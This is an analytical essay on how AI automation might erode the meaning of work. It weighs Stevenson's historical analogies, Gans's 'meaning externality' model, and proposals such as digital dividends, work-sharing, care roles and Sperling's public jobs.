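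*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds a similar pattern across whole occupations. The jobs that 2013 estimates rated easiest to automate were those that workers found less satisfying and less meaningful. That relationship weakens or even reverses with 2023 estimates, which account for large language models and include teachers, therapists and senior executives among those exposed. Different research teams produced the two sets of estimates, so part of the change may reflect how each team defined exposure. Exposure also measures what AI could do in a job, so it is weak evidence of whether an employer will use AI to replace the worker or to take over the paperwork.

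### Losing value before losing the job

The housewives Stevenson describes used the machines that changed their work, but the economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models a loss that can begin before anyone in a workplace uses the machine. Besides pay, the workers in his model value producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on their contribution. A machine that could credibly replace a worker weakens the second even if the firm keeps her, because she knows the firm could manage without her.

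If wages adjust fully when a job loses meaning, the firm has to pay more to make up for the loss. If they adjust only partly, the worker bears some of the loss. A higher wage also makes the machine more attractive to the firm, so the loss of meaning can itself make automation more likely.

For example, suppose a technical writer earns $50,000 a year, and knowing that the work depends on her is worth another $8,000 to her. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) A machine that could do the job equally well would cost $52,000 a year to run, so the firm has no reason to use it. Then the developer demonstrates the machine in public. Being needed is now worth only $2,000 to the writer, so she wants $6,000 more to stay. At $56,000 she costs more than the machine, and the developer can charge the firm up to $4,000 a year for a license. The developer profits, but running the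 machine takes $52,000 a year, and the writer had willingly done the same work for $50,000. If the firm had instead raised her pay by $3,000 and she had stayed, she would have borne the other $3,000 of the loss.

Gans calls this side effect a "meaning externality" because the developer who causes the loss does not pay for it. He also distinguishes making a machine better, which improves output, from merely publicizing it, which only weakens human work.

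The model supports Stevenson's claim that people can feel superfluous while they still have jobs, and it adds a reason why markets might cause this too often. Unlike her account, it doesn't require a phase of harder work and rising standards first. It also assumes that workers will trade money and meaning for each other. This is compatible with Stevenson's view that income does not buy purpose, because a raise may persuade a writer to stay without making her feel needed again. But the paper is theoretical, and it would take surveys and experiments to find out how much workers would mind being replaceable. The answer probably varies a good deal between, say, a novelist and a warehouse picker.

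### How well the comparison holds

Many American women closed the meaning gap by taking jobs, which would no longer be an option if AI could do nearly all paid work. The housewives' history shows that people can recover when machines devalue their work if they can move into another kind that brings more prestige and its own income. Under full automation, people would have to move in the opposite direction, out of jobs and into roles that bring less prestige today. The men in Stevenson's second case are the closer precedent in this respect, and she describes their adjustment as a failure so far.

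It is also unclear how much appliances caused the discontent. Stevenson lists the legal and social barriers that women faced, and a woman kept at home by custom could have been unhappy with or without a washing machine. To separate the two causes, it would help to know whether women whose families bought appliances early became discontented sooner than women who still did the laundry by hand. Stevenson relies on Friedan's description and cites no survey of how many women felt this way.

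In *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2009) found that American women had become less happy since the 1970s, in absolute terms and relative to men, although their lives had improved by many objective measures. The relative decline appeared in several datasets, across demographic groups and in other industrialized countries. If new roles had cured the discontent of the 1960s, one would expect women's happiness to have risen. It is also surprising that women in the 1970s typically reported higher well-being than men, only a decade or so after Friedan described their crisis. One possible explanation is that a woman could have been cheerful while finding little point in her housework.

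Marinescu attributes the decline to changing norms. Satisfaction fell among both working mothers and mothers who stayed at home, so having a job is unlikely to be the whole explanation. She suggests that both groups came to measure themselves against a new ideal of the woman who "has it all", a successful career and a successful family. The pattern would also fit anything else that affected both groups, such as the growing loneliness that Stevenson describes elsewhere in her chapter. Marinescu concludes that in a world without work, abundance will not make people happy if the norm is still to have a career. She adds that wages now push people into activity, and that nothing comparable would push them toward whatever makes their lives worth living.

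Stevenson does not discuss the decline in women's happiness alongside the story of the appliances, but her text suggests how she would explain it. She concludes that societies should widen the range of roles in which people can take pride, not that everyone should move into a job. On that view, the decline is what we would expect from Greer's warning, since women gained careers while society kept judging them by how much they achieved at work and at home. The time-use figures lend this some support, because mothers who took on paid work ended up with slightly longer weeks.

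Stevenson's reply is consistent, but she has less history to rely on, because people in the twentieth century tried Friedan's remedy on a large scale and Greer's hardly at all. The best precedents in Stevenson's chapters are school and retirement. When American farms needed fewer workers, families sent their children to high school, and Stevenson credits this change with giving teenagers a protected adolescence and new ways to gain status. Pensions later did something similar for old people. Both changes took millions of people out of paid work and gave them a respected place in society, and few would want to reverse either. But students are preparing for jobs and pensioners have finished with them, so some of the respect for both roles comes from their connection to paid work. For adults in midlife, the nearest precedent is the housewife before the washing machine, whose standing depended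 partly on doing work her family could not do without.

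## Whether care, community and leisure could take the place of paid work

Most of Stevenson's substitutes for a job are things people already do without pay. In her 2019 chapter, she says work is broader than employment. Fathers, for example, do less paid work than in the 1960s but more work in total when childcare and housework are included. She raises the point because unpaid work is some guide to whether people could find meaningful ways to spend their time outside a job. It is only a rough guide, because most of these fathers also had jobs, and we can't tell from the figures how they would have felt with the childcare alone.

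### How societies have cut paid work before

Paid work has been shrinking for a long time. Stevenson shows that average annual working hours have fallen fairly steadily since 1970 in France, Germany and Japan, and by less in the United States and Britain. Longer schooling and retirement, which few people would reverse, also took whole years of paid work out of people's lives. Economic growth contributed to these changes, but they also depended on governments passing child labor laws and setting up pensions, and on working adults supporting the people who no longer worked.

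Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, made a similar argument in *AI, Unemployment and Work*, an April 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He points out that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week involve roughly the same amount of work. The first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful, and the difference is how a society distributes the work. American working hours fell from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today without a matching rise in unemployment. Over the same period, the share of a person's life spent working fell from about 30 percent to 10 percent.

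Tabarrok's figures also imply that longer childhoods, retirements and lives reduced work's share of life at least as much as fewer working hours per year did. A year has 8,760 hours, so 3,000 hours of work fill about 34 percent of it and 1,800 fill about 21 percent. For work to take up 30 percent of a whole life in 1870 and 10 percent today, people must have worked in nearly nine-tenths of their years then and in about half of them now.

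The two scenarios would, however, affect people's sense of purpose very differently. On a three-day week everyone keeps a job title, coworkers and a routine, while at 40 percent unemployment the people without jobs lose all three. Sharing work would preserve much of what Stevenson fears people will lose, but employers may not offer shorter weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes a technology executive at Dun & Bradstreet who used AI to cut eight hours of work to two and concluded that he could now get 20 hours' worth done.

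American health insurance is another obstacle to sharing work, according to *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* by Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under President Clinton. A firm that needs 4,000 hours of work a week can hire 100 people for 40 hours each or 125 people for 32 hours, but with 125 it has to insure 25 percent more workers. Governments could solve this problem with subsidies or by separating insurance from employment. Sharing work also requires enough work to share, and under full automation there might be very little.

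### Caring for children and relatives

Of Stevenson's alternatives, caring for someone comes closest to providing what a job does besides pay. Looking after a baby or a frail parent gives the carer a daily schedule, a clear role in the family, and a person who depends on them. Care also gives people something to strive for. Stevenson writes that women without jobs often worked toward a better life for their families by educating their children and managing household resources carefully.

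Stevenson expects care to resist automation because part of its value comes from being given by a person. A robot may be able to look after a bedridden old person, she writes, but it is unlikely to provide the joy of connecting with another human being. She is sure there will be more paid jobs in care, and she hopes higher incomes will also let people work less and look after friends and family without pay.

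Her evidence is thin. For the importance of relationships, she cites a 2024 paper by Gold and colleagues on what romantic relationships and parenting contribute to meaning in life, but she reports no numbers from it. Neither of her chapters compares full-time carers with similar people who have jobs. Caring can also be exhausting. Sperling says looking after a child with a serious disability is often a nearly full-time job, and he counts only about 1.5 million skilled support workers for the 8 to 16 million Americans with conditions such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy. The shortage leaves plenty of useful care to do, but it also means some parents already do more than they can bear.

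Not everyone has someone to care for. Some people have no children or close relatives, and most parents have decades ahead of them after their children leave home. Both groups would need a role outside the family.

### Volunteering and community life

A volunteer can have a weekly schedule, a title such as coach or treasurer, and regular company. Stevenson's best data are on volunteering and community events, which the Japanese ikigai survey found were more closely tied to purpose than income was.

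She also hopes that community groups can rebuild trust. In *Rethinking Work in the Age of AI*, an interview in the school newspaper Tatler, she recommends clubs, choirs and pickleball leagues, especially ones that bring different kinds of people together. She reasons that people contribute to a common good when they expect others to do the same. If subway passengers think nobody else pays the fare, for example, they feel like suckers and jump the turnstile.

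By the same reasoning, a community could get stuck with few volunteers. If hardly anyone helps run the youth club, others have less reason to volunteer, even if they have plenty of free time. Stevenson says that trust is now very low, so people who lose their jobs to AI may find few clubs ready to accept them.

### Friendship and shared free time

Friends offer connection, but usually not much structure or social standing. Americans have also been spending less time with them. Stevenson reports that the average fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. The 2020 figure comes from a pandemic year, but she says most of the decline had already happened. Church attendance, union membership and participation in social clubs are down too. One in three Americans report being lonely, and a quarter say nobody gives them social or emotional support.

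A shortage of free time is unlikely to be the main reason Americans have spent less and less time with friends this century. Stevenson cites time-use research that found American leisure rose markedly between the mid-1960s and the early 2000s. Americans thus entered the century with more leisure than their parents had, so free time evidently does not produce community by itself.

Leisure can give people skills to be proud of and, through a band or a team, people to enjoy them with. But its value depends partly on whether other people are free at the same time, which is why Stevenson thinks weekends, evenings and school calendars have mattered for well-being as well as the total number of hours. Suppose five friends each have three days off a week. If they are all off from Friday to Sunday, they can meet on any of three days. If each friend's days off fall at random, the share of days on which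 all five are free is

(3/7)⁵ ≈ 0.014

or about five days a year.

Finding a common time to meet would be hardest while AI had displaced only some workers. A person without a job would be free on Tuesdays while her friends were at the office. If hardly anyone had a job, this would be much easier, though people would still need a reason to meet. A three-day work week with the same days off for everyone would also avoid most of the problem.

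### What Stevenson wants to change

Stevenson argues that unpaid roles such as caregiver, mentor, coach, volunteer, artist and friend become sturdy sources of pride when they are "recognized, resourced, and synchronized with others' time". Her first chapter suggests more funding for education, worker training, the arts and community service. But neither chapter explains how a government could give a good neighbor the same standing as a good lawyer, or which of these roles it should pay for.

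People would also need an income. According to the Ford School, Stevenson's digital dividend would work somewhat like Alaska's Permanent Fund, which gives residents a yearly share of the state's oil revenue. She would also lower taxes on workers and raise them on capital such as AI. The United States now taxes labor at about 26 percent and software and equipment at roughly 5 percent, by estimates from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo that Sperling cites. Lower labor taxes would keep more people in jobs, while a dividend would help people live without one. Marinescu has also proposed a digital dividend, an unconditional payment funded by a small sales tax on the digital sector. She told Empiricrafting's podcast that the payment is meant for a future in which many jobs disappear for good, because most American benefits now require people to have a job or look for one.

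Stevenson thinks the way politicians describe the payment will matter. She told Tatler that AI systems learn from what people have written and what they click on, so everyone has contributed and has a right to a share. She contrasts this with the usual view of redistribution as taking from those who succeed and giving to those who fail. If the public accepted her description, recipients might feel less like dependents. But being paid for past contributions is unlikely to make anyone feel needed, and people would still have to find something to do.

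### What would replace the push of a wage

Marinescu thinks a world without jobs may need "market-like mechanisms" to push people toward their ikigai, because nothing else would do so the way wages push people to work. She adds that AI products might even push people away from it by capturing their attention for profit.

Stevenson partly concedes the point. She told Tatler that if everybody received the same income whatever they did, "you might play video games all day", and that it is hard to motivate people to work for a common pool. She was talking about economic output, and she expects this problem to shrink once capital produces most of what people consume. But volunteering is also work for a common pool, and Stevenson does not explain why people would be more willing to do it.

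Stevenson said that time would stay scarce even in a rich world, so people would still have to choose between scrolling on their phones now and feeling better later. Her closest answer to this difficulty is that people can encourage each other. She urged her student interviewers to go home and tell their parents to join a league or a choir. Governments could pay people to volunteer, but payment might spoil the activity. Stevenson notes that the Industrial Revolution introduced external incentives that could undermine people's own motivation.

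The guaranteed-income trial that Marinescu cites offers some evidence on what people do when they receive money they don't have to work for. Sarah Miller, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. In results they published in 2024, the first group worked one to two fewer hours a week than the second and spent more of that time on leisure than on any other activity. Their stress and mental health improved at first, but the gains faded after the first year.

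These results do little to support Stevenson's case, because people did not spend most of the time they gained on care or community work. But they gained only an hour or two a week, which is not much to build a new life around. The payments came to $12,000 a year, too little for most people to live on, and recipients knew they would end, so quitting a job would have been a serious risk. Recipients also lived among people who still had jobs and expected others to have them. A trial that pays scattered individuals for three years can't show how customs, schedules and local clubs might change if most people lost their jobs.

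### Whether unpaid activity would still achieve anything

Even highly motivated people might find that their efforts made no difference. The philosopher John Danaher raises this worry in his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, and Marinescu uses two of his arguments. The first, which Danaher calls the severance problem, is that machines cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, so people lose their sense of achievement. The second, the agency problem, is that people lose chances to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues.

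The strength of these arguments depends on whether an activity matters because of its result or because of who does it. Suppose a retired engineer tutors children in mathematics and an AI tutor teaches them better. The children no longer need her to learn mathematics, but if they also come because an adult they know takes an interest in them, she still gives them something the AI doesn't. Parents and friends are less exposed to the severance problem than tutors are, and people who deliver food to the poor are probably more exposed.

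Marinescu finds a possible answer in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, whose hero, Hirayama, cleans public toilets in Tokyo. He takes pride in the job, photographs trees and helps a lost child, and Marinescu thinks his attitude gives his life meaning, whatever work he does. If so, people could bring the same attitude to unpaid activities such as gardening. But Hirayama has a paid job, and the toilets would be dirty without him. We can't tell from the film whether he would take the same care if a robot had already cleaned them.

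Stevenson does not discuss Danaher. She ends her 2025 chapter hoping to rebuild meaning on "roles that machines cannot want", but a machine may do a job better than a person without wanting to. Her earlier remark about the bedridden patient is a better reply to Danaher, because there she identifies something the patient gets only from a human being. That reply works well for care and friendship, but less well for much of volunteering.

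### Sperling's case for keeping people in jobs

Sperling (2026) argues in *On AI* that even if AI destroys many existing jobs, policy should aim for full employment by creating new ones rather than help people live without work. He thinks plans for universal payments give too little weight to the purpose and social connection that work provides, and to the bargaining power workers have when jobs are plentiful. Such plans could also use up money that might have created jobs. He doesn't discuss Stevenson, but he criticizes plans modeled on Alaska's fund, which her dividend resembles.

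Sperling's alternative is "double dignity jobs", decently paid work that supports the dignity of others, such as caring for old people, teaching young children or advising former prisoners. He gives the example of 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each, which would cost $1.5 trillion a year. That is about half his estimate for a universal basic income, which is over $3 trillion.

As evidence, Sperling cites the Civilian Conservation Corps, a 1930s program that gave unemployed Americans public work. Participants lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. But the program also housed and fed them, so the gains may not have come from a sense of purpose. He also cites a poll about a future in which machines do almost all paid work. Americans preferred, by two to one, to make aid depend on some form of effort or contribution. This suggests that an unconditional dividend might be unpopular,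 but it does not show that the dividend would leave recipients without purpose.

Stevenson and Sperling agree on more than their proposals suggest. Both value care, and Sperling finds it inconsistent that looking after a neighbor's disabled child counts as a job while looking after one's own does not. He would consider tax relief or even pay for serious unpaid care, with checks against fraud, which would put Stevenson's idea of recognition into practice. She would object to making a job the main proof of a person's worth, since she wants to "decouple dignity from any single labor-market script". He is also planning for a world in which AI does not end most human work, while she asks in her second chapter what would happen if people became unnecessary in production.

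In her texts, Stevenson does not say whether governments should spend the gains from AI on a dividend or on jobs like those Sperling proposes when they can't afford both. The choice would matter most to the midlife workers she worries about. A public job could give a laid-off 50-year-old accountant a salary and a title within months, while respect for unpaid roles might take a generation to grow. But Sperling concedes that not every displaced worker can do care work or wants to. He cites research by David Autor and colleagues on American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Employment there eventually recovered through health, education and other service jobs, but the new jobs went more to people entering the labor market than to the workers who had lost the old ones.
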